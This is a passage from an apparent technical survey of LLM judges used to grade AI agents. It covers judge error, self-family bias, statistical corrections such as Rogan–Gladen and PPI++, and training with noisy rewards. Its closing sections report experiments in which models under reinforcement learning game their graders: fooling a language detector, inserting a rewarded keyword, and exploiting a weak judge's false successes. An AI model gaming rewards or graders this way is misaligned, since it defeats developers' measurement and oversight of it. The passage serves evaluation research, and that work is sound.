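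The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by tested success rate. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten points, the judge preferred the worse agent in only 0.9% of pairs, compared with 31% of closer pairs (confidence interval 12% to 50%). For pairs less than five points apart, it preferred the worse agent 45% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The other three judges did about as well or worse on the close pairs. None of the four judges produced a statistically significant ranking of the 11 best agents.

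The high overall correlation is weak evidence that the judge can separate agents with similar success rates, which is what developers usually need it to do. The weakest agent succeeded on 28% of tasks and the strongest on 87%, and almost any sensible judge can rank agents across such a wide range. In the top half of the ranking, more than half of the pairs of agents were less than ten percentage points apart.

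The 31% includes more than differential error. Noise in the measured success rates may account for some of it, and a judge with equal error rates across agents would also get some close pairs wrong by chance. But chance can't easily explain why the judge ranked two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 second and third, when their success rates of 77% and 74% put them seventh and ninth. It placed both above Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on 84% and 87% of tasks. The definition of success may be responsible, as on tau-bench, because the scoring instructions put following policy ahead of completing the task.

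In *GAUGE*, three people also rated 150 conversations by how it would have felt to be the customer, without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%). Satisfaction therefore did not predict task completion. The raters were not judging completion, so the 57.5% is not a judge's error rate. The main judge's scores did predict completion, since conversations it scored at 5 or more failed half as often as conversations overall.

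### When the label source changes the winner

Whether agents are ranked by human labels, a judge or a set of rules can change which agent comes first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) ranked the four AgentRewardBench agents by each kind of label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first under the expert labels, but GPT-4o came first under a GPT-4o-mini judge. The benchmarks' own rules also reversed the order of one of the six pairs of agents.

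The two leading agents were almost tied, however. Experts passed 33.9% of Claude's runs and 32.8% of GPT-4o's. When the benchmarks that all four agents attempted are weighted equally, the rates are 30.0% and 27.6%, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. The judge ranked a different agent first than the experts did, but the expert labels had not established a winner either.

Software tests raise the same problem. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used stricter tests to recheck the passing patches from the top 30 SWE-bench Verified submissions. The stricter tests rejected between 11% and 23% of an agent's passes, depending on the agent, which is more variation than chance would produce. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and the stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of the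 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied.

When Dong and colleagues deleted the same share of passes at random, about eight pairs reversed as well, so those reversals alone are not strong evidence that differential error in the tests changed the ranking. Neighbouring agents' scores are so close that almost any change of labels reorders them. A count of reversals is evidence of differential error only if it exceeds what an equally inaccurate but impartial source of labels would produce. In Li's SWE-bench comparisons, too, the judges put the worse version ahead no more often than the simulated impartial judge did, and the evidence for differential error comes from the size and direction of that error.

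### Whether judges favour their own family

Many developers use a judge from the same company as one of the agents, and such a judge might favour models from its own family. This bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's work simply because the work is better. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared chat answers from the same four families, making 9,312 judgments in all. A simple measure of bias, how much more each judge supported its own family than the others, had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of that family's answers. This measure was misleading because it made Qwen, the best family, seem very biased and Yi, the worst, seem impartial.

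The better method keeps the answers fixed and compares the judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave the same answers 54.4%. The 7.6-point difference is the family preference. By this measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain part of the preference.

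Other studies of written answers also mostly found that judges favor their own model family, with some exceptions. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that Claude and GPT judges still gave their own families higher scores, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models, while Llama judges showed no strong preference. In the second study, the bias was relatively small for criteria that a judge can verify, such as whether an answer followed an instruction. Family preference may therefore be weaker when a judge decides whether an agent completed a concrete task.

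The results for agents are mixed. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used four judges to score agents that handle customer complaints. Each judge favoured its own model family most, though GPT-5 did so least strongly. The scores measure service quality, which is more subjective than task completion.

Li tested 14 combinations of judge and agent from the same family on AgentRewardBench and found three differences whose intervals excluded zero. A Claude judge passed Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, a Qwen judge passed Qwen's successful runs 10.8 points more often, and a Llama judge passed Llama's failed runs 7.9 points less often. Awuni and colleagues recommend comparing such results across judges. All 15 judges were lenient towards Claude's failures, by 5.0 points on average, and strict towards Llama's, by 6.7, so the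 Claude and Llama judges treated their own families' failures much as the other judges did.

*GAUGE* claims to isolate self-preference by comparing two judges. Relative to GPT-5.5's ratings, Claude Opus 4.8's ratings were 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. This difference doesn't show which judge is biased. Four configurations of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, second, fourth and fifth by success rate. The Claude judge placed them between fourth and eighth, and the GPT judge placed them between eighth and eleventh. Both judges ranked these Claude agents too low, so at least part of the difference could come from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude. Both also ranked the GPT-5.5 agent first, although it was third by success rate.

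### What an experiment would have to vary

Almost all of this evidence is observational. Stronger agents also write differently, take more or fewer steps and use more computing time, so the correlation between ability and false acceptance doesn't establish which of these influences the judge. Li randomised only the agent's final message, which had no detectable effect. The judges in the main coding study never saw the agent's final message or name, so neither can explain the pattern there.

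To isolate the cause, an experiment would have to change one feature of a run while keeping its outcome the same. For coding agents, a researcher could rewrite a weak agent's failed patch in the style of a stronger one, rerun the tests to confirm that it still fails, and have the same judge grade both versions. For the tau-bench reversal, the researcher could split each of Claude's mixed turns into a tool call and a separate message. This would leave the database unchanged, so if GPT-6 Sol then preferred Claude, the mixed turns would be the cause. Telling the judge to grade only the final state would show how much the result depends on the definition of success. Ameur and colleagues have registered a paired test of how a run's presentation affects the judge, but have not yet carried it out.

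Testing whether a judge prefers its own model family would require varying the name and the text separately. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) varied only the name, giving judges identical texts under different filenames. The label had a small consistent effect, and effects specific to the context were often larger. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that real model names carry a reputation, so a judge that favours the label "Claude" may be responding to that reputation rather than to a shared family. Varying only the text would require runs that take the same actions but use wording typical of different families.

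An agent's ability is harder to manipulate. Bodhwani and colleagues came closest by running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations and putting tight limits on output, steps or errors in four of them. These limits cut the success rate from about 65% to 5%, and the judge's scores perfectly separated the restricted agents from the others. But most of the restricted runs broke off in the middle, which makes their failures unusually easy to spot. A better test would give one model different amounts of time to think, let every run finish, and compare how often the judge marks its failures as successes on the same tasks.

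## Correcting a judged success rate for known error

If developers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can estimate the agent's true success rate from the judge's verdicts. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Their formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is named after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

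The judged success rate, q, equals TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate). Solving for the base rate gives

estimated success rate = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting the false-success rate (FPR) removes the passes that the judge would give even to an agent that never succeeded. Dividing by TPR − FPR, which is J, reverses the shrinkage. The example judge passes 24% of runs by the agent whose true success rate is 20%, so the corrected estimate is (24% − 10%) / 70% = 20%.

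In practice the developer has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a group of runs with both a judge verdict and a reference label. The corrected rate then has three sources of uncertainty: the number of judged runs (n), the number of calibration failures (m0) and the number of calibration successes (m1). With p for the estimated success rate, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

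variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m0 + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m1] / J²

Suppose the developer has 1,000 judged runs, plus 50 calibration runs that failed and 50 that succeeded. The 95% interval for the agent's success rate is then about ±11 points, from 9% to 31%. The estimated false-success rate contributes 79% of the variance, because it applies to the four fifths of runs that fail. The 1,000 judged runs contribute 12% and the estimated recall 9%. Judging a million more runs would therefore narrow the interval only to about ±10 points.

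The calibration set also takes more labeling than it appears to. To find 50 successes from an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, someone has to label about 250 runs. The share of successes among those runs would estimate the agent's success rate to within 5 percentage points without a judge.

### Weak judges and impossible estimates

The formula divides any error in the developer's estimate of q − FPR by J, so a three-point error becomes about four points when J is 0.7 and 30 points when J is 0.1. J was close to that low on tau-bench's retail tasks, where Li measured 0.11 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.13 for GPT-5 mini. When J is zero, no formula can recover the success rate from the judge's verdicts.

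The corrected success rate can also fall below 0% or above 100%. The example judge passes 13.5% of runs by the agent whose true success rate is 5%. On average, it would pass 5 of 50 calibration failures, but nearly a quarter of the time it would pass 7 or more. The estimated false-success rate would then be at least 14%, making the corrected success rate negative. The corrected rate exceeds 100% when the judge passes a larger share of all runs than of the calibration successes.

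Developers usually replace estimates below 0% with 0% and those above 100% with 100%, but this doesn't make them accurate. An estimate outside this range suggests that the calibration set is too small or that the judge's error rates on it differ from its error rates on the agent being graded.

### Better intervals, and when labels alone do better

The variance formula can understate the uncertainty from a small calibration set. If the judge passes all ten calibration successes, the formula assigns no uncertainty to its estimated recall of 100%. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each calibration group, and they adjust the judged runs similarly. They simulated a judge with a false-success rate of 30% and a false-failure rate of 10%, using 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration labels. The adjusted intervals contained the true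 success rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at the few success rates where the judge's errors nearly cancel out.

They also work out how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels between failures and successes. For an accurate judge, the best ratio is roughly

failures / successes = (1/q − 1) × √(FPR / FNR)

A pilot of about ten failures and ten successes gives first estimates of the error rates. For the example judge and the 20% agent, the ratio of failures to successes is 2.2, so 100 labels should cover 69 failures and 31 successes. That narrows the interval from ±10.7 to ±9.8 points. An ordinary random sample of 100 runs would contain about 80 failures and 20 successes and give an equally narrow interval.

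The same random sample of 100 labels gives ±7.8 points on its own, so here the correction is worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues derive when this happens. Even with unlimited judged runs, the correction beats labels alone only if

J² × p(1 − p) > (1 − p) × FPR(1 − FPR) + p × TPR(1 − TPR)

The example judge never meets this condition. It comes closest at a success rate of 43%, where the two methods tie. A judge with a 10% error rate in each direction would meet it for success rates between about 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and none was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark.

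### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the labels because it corrects the judge's pass rate directly, without estimating the two error rates. The developer labels a random sample of the agent's own runs, subtracts the true success rate on that sample from the judge's pass rate, and then subtracts the difference from the judge's pass rate on the other runs. Suppose the judge passes 24% of 1,000 unlabelled runs. It also passes 26 of 100 labelled runs, but only 21 of the 100 succeeded. The judge's pass rate was five points too high on the labelled runs, so the PPI estimate is 24% − 5% = 19%.

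An improved version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = success rate in labelled runs + λ × (judged rate in unlabelled runs − judged rate in labelled runs)

With λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The developer chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which for the example judge is about 0.56 and gives 21% + 0.56 × (24% − 26%) = 19.9%. As J approaches zero, so does the best λ, so the PPI++ estimate stays stable and approaches the estimate from the labels alone.

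The table shows the expected 95% intervals for the 20% agent with 1,000 judged runs and another 100 randomly chosen runs that are both judged and labeled.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.8 points |
| Labels alone | ±7.8 points |
| PPI | ±7.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.1 points |

With PPI++, the 100 labels and the judge's verdicts together give an estimate about as precise as 164 labels alone would. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order of the three corrections holds generally. For pass-or-fail verdicts and a random labelled sample, PPI++ has the lowest variance in large samples, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. In the paper's simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge correctly identified only 60% of successes and 60% of failures, Rogan–Gladen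 intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and a random 10% of the votes were treated as labelled. The 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide for PPI++, 35–44 for PPI and 76–96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful for a win rate. The 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give intervals of only about 23–26 points, so the judges do not seem to have narrowed the intervals even with PPI++.

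All these methods reduce the judge's output to pass or fail. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) keeps the judge's score and uses labelled examples to fit a curve that converts each score into an expected label. On 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, where the judge's J was about 0.41, this method gave 95% intervals of ±1.5 points, one-ninth as wide as the Rogan–Gladen intervals.

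That precision requires a calibration set with the same share of positive labels as the test set. When Landesberg and Narayan changed the calibration set's share to 30% or 70% and kept the test set's near 51%, their estimates were off by 14 points. The Rogan–Gladen estimates were off by less than one point on average.

PPI has the same weakness. Suppose the labelled runs come from an agent that succeeds half the time. The example judge gives that agent 45%, five points too low, so PPI would add five points to every score, raising the 20% agent's score from 24% to 29%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 20%, because the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. Lee and colleagues recommend the formula for this reason. A developer can reuse its calibration set for an agent with a different success rate, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

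### Calibration borrowed from another agent

A judge's error rates often depend on which agent produced the run, so rates measured on one version of an agent may be wrong for the next. The correction magnifies the effect of that difference on the estimated success rate. This is a risk for a developer who releases a new version every month and is tempted to reuse a calibration set.

Suppose the error rates come from the old version. Let p_new be the new version's true success rate and δ the effect of differential error on its score. The new version's judged rate is

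q_new = FPR_old + J_old × p_new + δ

Subtracting FPR_old and dividing by J_old gives

estimated success rate = p_new + δ / J_old

The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges δ, because it divides δ by J, which is less than 1. In the earlier example of a reversed comparison, a new version that was 4 points worse appeared 2.6 points better. There, δ was 5.4 points and J was 0.7, so the new version's corrected rate is 46% plus 7.7 points, or 53.7%. The old version's rate is 50%, so the apparent gain grows to 3.7 points. Correction can still help when two agents' success rates are far apart, because it then removes a lot of shrinkage, but there is little to remove when the rates are close.

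*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows this failure on real data, though with answers to exam questions instead of agent runs. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of a Mistral judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with one shared calibration set increased that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Separate calibration sets removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

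The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A small difference does not guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was compatible with zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help if the calibration set is still shared. PPI++ removes the bias caused by a different success rate only when λ equals 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

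Li tested borrowed calibration on agents, using the judge's error rates on each old version to correct the new version's score. The table shows the average size of the error in the difference between two agents' scores. The last column shows how much the error would grow with simulated judges whose error rates don't depend on the agent.

| Benchmark | Error without correction | Error with borrowed calibration | Growth in error | Growth with simulated judges |
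|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 3.8 points | 19.5 points | 5.2 times | 1.5–1.7 times |
| AgentRewardBench | 4.3 points | 6.7 points | 1.55 times | 0.85–1.0 times |

Correction also magnifies chance errors in the estimated rates, so it could perform badly even with an impartial judge. But the observed growth in error was larger than in every simulation, so chance alone can't explain it. On SWE-bench, borrowed calibration made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse, and 35% of the corrected rates fell outside 0–100%. On tau-bench, it made all 16 comparisons worse, with average errors of 28 points on airline tasks and 46 on retail tasks.

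The error grew so much on SWE-bench partly because the judges' median J on these pairs was only 0.19–0.38. It grew much less for Claude Opus 5.5, from 3.5 to 5.2 points, though that judge's set of verdicts was incomplete. The raw comparison also avoids much of the error in a single raw score. With the median error rates of Gemini 3.5 Flash, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would score about 20 points too high, but most of that inflation cancels when the developer subtracts one version's score from another's.

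### Correcting by type of run, and reporting a range

Agents produce different kinds of runs, so Ameur and colleagues consider measuring the judge's error rates and correcting for them separately for each type of run, such as short and long ones. This works if the judge treats runs of the same type and outcome alike, and if the calibration set contains both successes and failures of every type that the new agent produces.

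The second condition requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 types of run, defined by length, kind of task and number of tool calls, and required five labelled successes and five labelled failures of each. With 600 calibration labels, the types that met this requirement covered only 21% of the new agent's runs. With 4,800 labels, they still covered only 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own runs reduced the error to about two points.

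The protocol that Ameur and colleagues published in November 2026 gives a range for an agent's success rate when calibration doesn't cover all of its runs. In their example, calibration covers 80% of the runs, and the corrected successes among them amount to 44.5% of all runs. The other 20% could all be failures or all be successes, so the success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from the short runs would have given 43.1%, which is below the range. The protocol ranks one agent above another only if their ranges don't overlap after allowing for sampling error.

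A panel of judges can't reliably replace human labels. The patterns of agreement among three judges determine an agent's success rate if the judges' mistakes are independent for each type of run, but judges tend to share mistakes. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, increasing the overlap in mistakes raised the average error of this label-free method from 0.9 to 3.4 points. With human labels on a random 10% of runs, the error stayed at or below one point.

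Landesberg and Narayan propose a cheaper check before reusing calibration on a new system. The developer labels 50 to 200 of the system's outputs and tests whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the developer recalibrates or makes no claim about the system's average score. In the paper's main test, which used GPT-5's scores as the reference, a deliberately unhelpful model failed the check because its corrected scores were 31 points too high. The scores still correctly ranked it last, so the failed check ruled out only a claim about its average score.

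Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because with the example judge and the 20% agent, 100 labels would reliably detect only a bias of more than about eight points. A developer with 100 random labels from the new agent could instead use them for a PPI++ estimate, which wouldn't need the old calibration set.

### Paired audits of current runs

Li recommends a paired audit for comparing two versions. The developer chooses tasks at random, obtains reference labels for both versions' runs on those tasks, and applies PPI++ to the difference. The judge's verdicts on the other tasks add information. Because the labels come from the runs being compared, differential error can make the judge less useful but can't bias the result, apart from small-sample effects of choosing λ.

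In simulated audits of 80 tasks, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference on the full task set 94% of the time on both SWE-bench and AgentRewardBench. Intervals from the judge's verdicts alone contained it 80% of the time on SWE-bench and 77% on AgentRewardBench. But the total widths of the intervals show that using the judge saved few labels.

| Method with 80 labelled tasks | SWE-bench | AgentRewardBench |
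|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 14.9 points | 15.8 points |
| PPI | 19.8 points | 17.6 points |
| PPI++ | 14.2 points | 13.8 points |
| Extra labels where the judge's two verdicts differ | 15.0 points | 14.6 points |

PPI++ intervals were 5% narrower than intervals from labels alone on SWE-bench and 13% narrower on AgentRewardBench. Ordinary PPI was worse than using labels alone because it gives an unreliable judge full weight.

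The value of a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the labels. At best, the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). On AgentRewardBench, the median correlation was 0.62 for a single agent but 0.46 for the difference between two agents. On SWE-bench, the figures were 0.31 and 0.21. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so only the few tasks on which they differ help show which is better. Those tasks also seem harder to judge, since judges on AgentRewardBench passed a failed run more often if another agent had solved the task.

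Reliably comparing versions with similar success rates takes many labels. Suppose two versions' outcomes differ on 25% of tasks, their success rates differ by five percentage points, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Li calculates how many tasks need labels for both versions' runs, using the AgentRewardBench correlation of 0.46 for the judge.

| Claim | Labels alone | With the judge |
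|---|---|---|
| Difference on a fixed set of 300 tasks | 217 tasks | 202 tasks |
| Difference on a fixed set of 500 tasks | 305 tasks | 276 tasks |
| Difference on future tasks of the same kind | 778 tasks | 613 tasks |

A benchmark with 300 tasks can't support the last claim, even if someone labels every run. With the SWE-bench correlation of 0.21, using the judge would lower the number of tasks required only from 778 to about 740.

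Labeling responses directly can be much more informative than correcting a scorer's results. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, compared how often chatbots made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists after two different follow-up prompts. The difference was 11.3 points according to an automatic scorer. A Rogan–Gladen correction based on 48 calibration responses per prompt reduced it to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. When another language model directly rated the responses to both prompts in 300 matched cases, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Because a model rather than people produced these ratings, they may contain errors too.

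Developers also have to decide in advance when to stop labelling. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs each and recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Someone who stops as soon as the result looks decisive will therefore often be wrong. A confidence sequence, which is a wider interval designed for repeated checks, contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of the audits.

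### Choosing between correction, an audit and no claim

The evidence suggests the following procedure.

1. Define success, and decide whether the claim concerns one agent's success rate or a difference between agents. If the judge and the reference labels use different definitions, as GPT-6 Sol and the database check did on tau-bench, make no claim until they match. Crayton calls this putting the result in quarantine, because no statistical correction can repair it.
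2. If tests or a check of the final state can label every run cheaply, label every run and leave the judge out of the estimate.
3. Otherwise, label a random sample of the current agent's runs and use PPI++. To compare two versions, label both on the same tasks. Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum for a sound interval, but detecting a small difference takes hundreds.
4. If labels for the current agent are unavailable, use a Rogan–Gladen correction only when J is well above zero and there is good reason to think that the old error rates still apply. Report the uncertainty in those rates as well as in the score. Don't use borrowed rates to decide between close versions.
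5. If the calibration set covers only some types of run, report the range of success rates that the uncovered runs allow.
6. If J is near zero, or the interval is too wide for the decision, make no claim about the success rate or about which version is better. The judge's scores can still help to choose which comparison to audit first.

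## Training experiments with wrong rewards

A developer can train an agent on a judge's verdicts in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the agent to imitate only the runs that the judge passed. Reinforcement learning uses every verdict as a reward, so a false failure also makes the agent less likely to repeat something that worked.

### Imitating the runs that passed

When an agent is trained to imitate the runs a judge passed, the share of bad examples is one minus the judge's precision, or a third in the 1,000-run example. Generating more runs doesn't help, because it adds good and bad examples in the same proportion. Many of the bad examples would probably be unfinished runs, since passing those is the most common mistake judges make. An agent that imitates them could learn to stop early.

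The judge's 40 false failures remove good examples from the training data. The developer can replace them by generating more runs if the false failures are spread evenly over the tasks, but they may fall mostly on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader of language-model answers that rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Suppose that 150 of the agent's 200 successes are on easy tasks and 50 are on hard ones, and that the judge rejects 10% of the easy-task successes and half of the hard-task ones. It still makes 40 false failures, but the share of good examples that come from hard tasks, where the agent most needs practice, falls from 25% to 16%.

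A few bad examples can do a lot of harm if reinforcement learning follows. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models were trained to imitate a set of solutions, only 1.2% of which exploited a flaw in the grading program. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to exploit the flaw within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models discovered the flaw, and their performance only stalled. But the bad examples in this study contained a trick that works on every task, and most unfinished agent runs contain no such trick.

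### Why random errors shrink the signal

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same task several times, for example eight, and each run gets a reward of 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each run with its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes actions more likely if their run had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one. If all eight runs get the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the group.

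Suppose the judge's errors are random, so that they depend only on whether a run succeeded. The average reward is then TPR for a successful run and FPR for a failed one. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both, which leaves a difference of TPR − FPR, or J. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor. For large groups, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the difference in average advantage between successful and failed runs as

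advantage gap = J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of attempts that the judge passes. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task, the gap is 2.5 with a perfect judge and 1.64 with the example judge, so about two thirds of the signal remains.

The agent improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. According to the theory, random errors with a positive J only slow training down, and the agent eventually becomes as good as it would have with perfect rewards. If the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as many do, the agent instead settles at a level that depends on J.

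Judges with opposite biases can have the same J. On the full *OSReward* set, J calculated from the recalls published by Sun and colleagues is about 0.65 for both GPT-4o, which is lenient, and GPT-5.2, which is strict. On the hard subset, J is about 0.08 for both and 0.003 for Qwen3-VL-30B, the most lenient judge. If an agent's failures looked like those in the hard subset, rewards from these judges would contain almost no information about whether it had succeeded.

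Cost pushes developers towards the weaker judges. Sun and colleagues estimate that even a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with their own OS-Shepherd-9B.

### The two errors at the same J

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. Software tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers flipped some of the results at random. They trained the model five times per setting, for 1,410 steps each time. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

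| False-success rate | False-failure rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The results change direction near a J of zero, as predicted. At a J of 0.3, the model gained 3.2 points when all the errors were false failures and 1.8 points when they were all false successes. This is some of the most direct evidence that false successes are worse, but the 1.4-point difference is only about eight validation problems.

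Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their theory of late training, but that theory predicts the opposite, with the last mistakes disappearing faster when there are no false failures.

The advantage formula offers a better explanation. At a success rate of 12.8%, a grader that makes only false failures passes about 4% of attempts, and one that makes only false successes passes 74%. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the signal when passes are rare, so for large groups the advantage gap is 1.56 with false failures and 0.68 with false successes. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because most groups graded with false failures contain no pass. These figures assume that all problems are equally hard. The order reverses above a success rate of 50%. If the formula is right, random false successes damage training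 more than random false failures when the agent is weak, and less when it is strong.

### A grid that can't separate the errors

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with 25 combinations of false-success and false-failure rates, each between 5% and 50%. Ten pairs of settings have the same two rates swapped, such as 5% false successes and 50% false failures against 50% and 5%. The setting with more false failures scored higher in six of these pairs, lower in three and the same in one. The average difference was about half a point, and each setting had essentially one training run.

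Plesner and colleagues explain that their experiment could not have found a preference between the two kinds of error, because they drew the errors once for each group of attempts instead of once per attempt. One random draw decided whether every pass in the group became a failure, and another decided whether every failure became a pass. If neither happened, the rewards were correct. If both happened, the rewards were exactly reversed. If only one happened, all the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing from the group. Swapping the two error rates does not change the probability of any of these outcomes. Gupta and Joshi cite this work as advice to prioritise precision, but Plesner and colleagues reject that reading of the grid in the current version of their paper.

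Plesner and colleagues also varied how the errors were distributed. When they reversed all the rewards in a random 10% of groups, Qwen3 8B finished with a score of 0.883, almost the same as with correct rewards (0.884). When they reversed the rewards of 10% of individual attempts, it finished at 0.863. GLM4 9B scored 0.895 with reversed groups and 0.835 with reversed individual attempts. A judge grades runs one at a time, so the result for individual attempts is probably the better guide to the effect of its errors, although errors on the same task are likely to be correlated.

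They also replaced the software tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for correct rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. The decline is consistent with the model exploiting the smaller judge's false successes. But the comparison can't show that low precision caused the decline, because each judge was used to train only one model, and its precision was measured on that model's outputs, which differed in quality from the other model's.

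### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Real judges tend to wrongly accept or reject runs with particular features rather than make mistakes at random, and a model in training can learn to produce those features. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect grader and used it to train two small models. With correct rewards, the models' success rate rose from about 20% to about 90%.

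Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly delayed learning, and false failures that the model could avoid had the same effect. In one extreme test, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-failure rate started near 100%. Of the two models tested, one learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

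False successes that the model could produce had very different effects. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, its false-success rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, so the model learned nothing more from the groups of attempts, and its accuracy stalled. When the grader accepted any answer containing a certain word, accuracy levelled off at 64% if the model could add the word to an otherwise normal solution, but fell to 0.6% if the word came with a bad way of solving the problem. Accuracy with correct rewards was 86%.

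Egashira and colleagues explain the outcome by how often the model produces the rewarded feature before training and whether that feature correlates with right or wrong answers. A common feature that correlates with wrong answers leads to collapse, because training reinforces the bad method. If the feature correlates with right answers, performance tends to stall, even if the feature was rare at first. A rare feature that correlates with wrong answers usually disappears before the model can exploit it.

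The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how training will turn out. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the grader accepted by limiting it to one side of the correct value. The initial false-success rate fell, but the models ended up worse because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. A J measured before training has the same problem, because it describes the model's old outputs, and the model may soon produce mostly outputs that the grader wrongly accepts.

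When the perfect grader was used on one step in ten, most of the runs that had stalled were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the rewarded feature alongside correct work.

### How the results fit together

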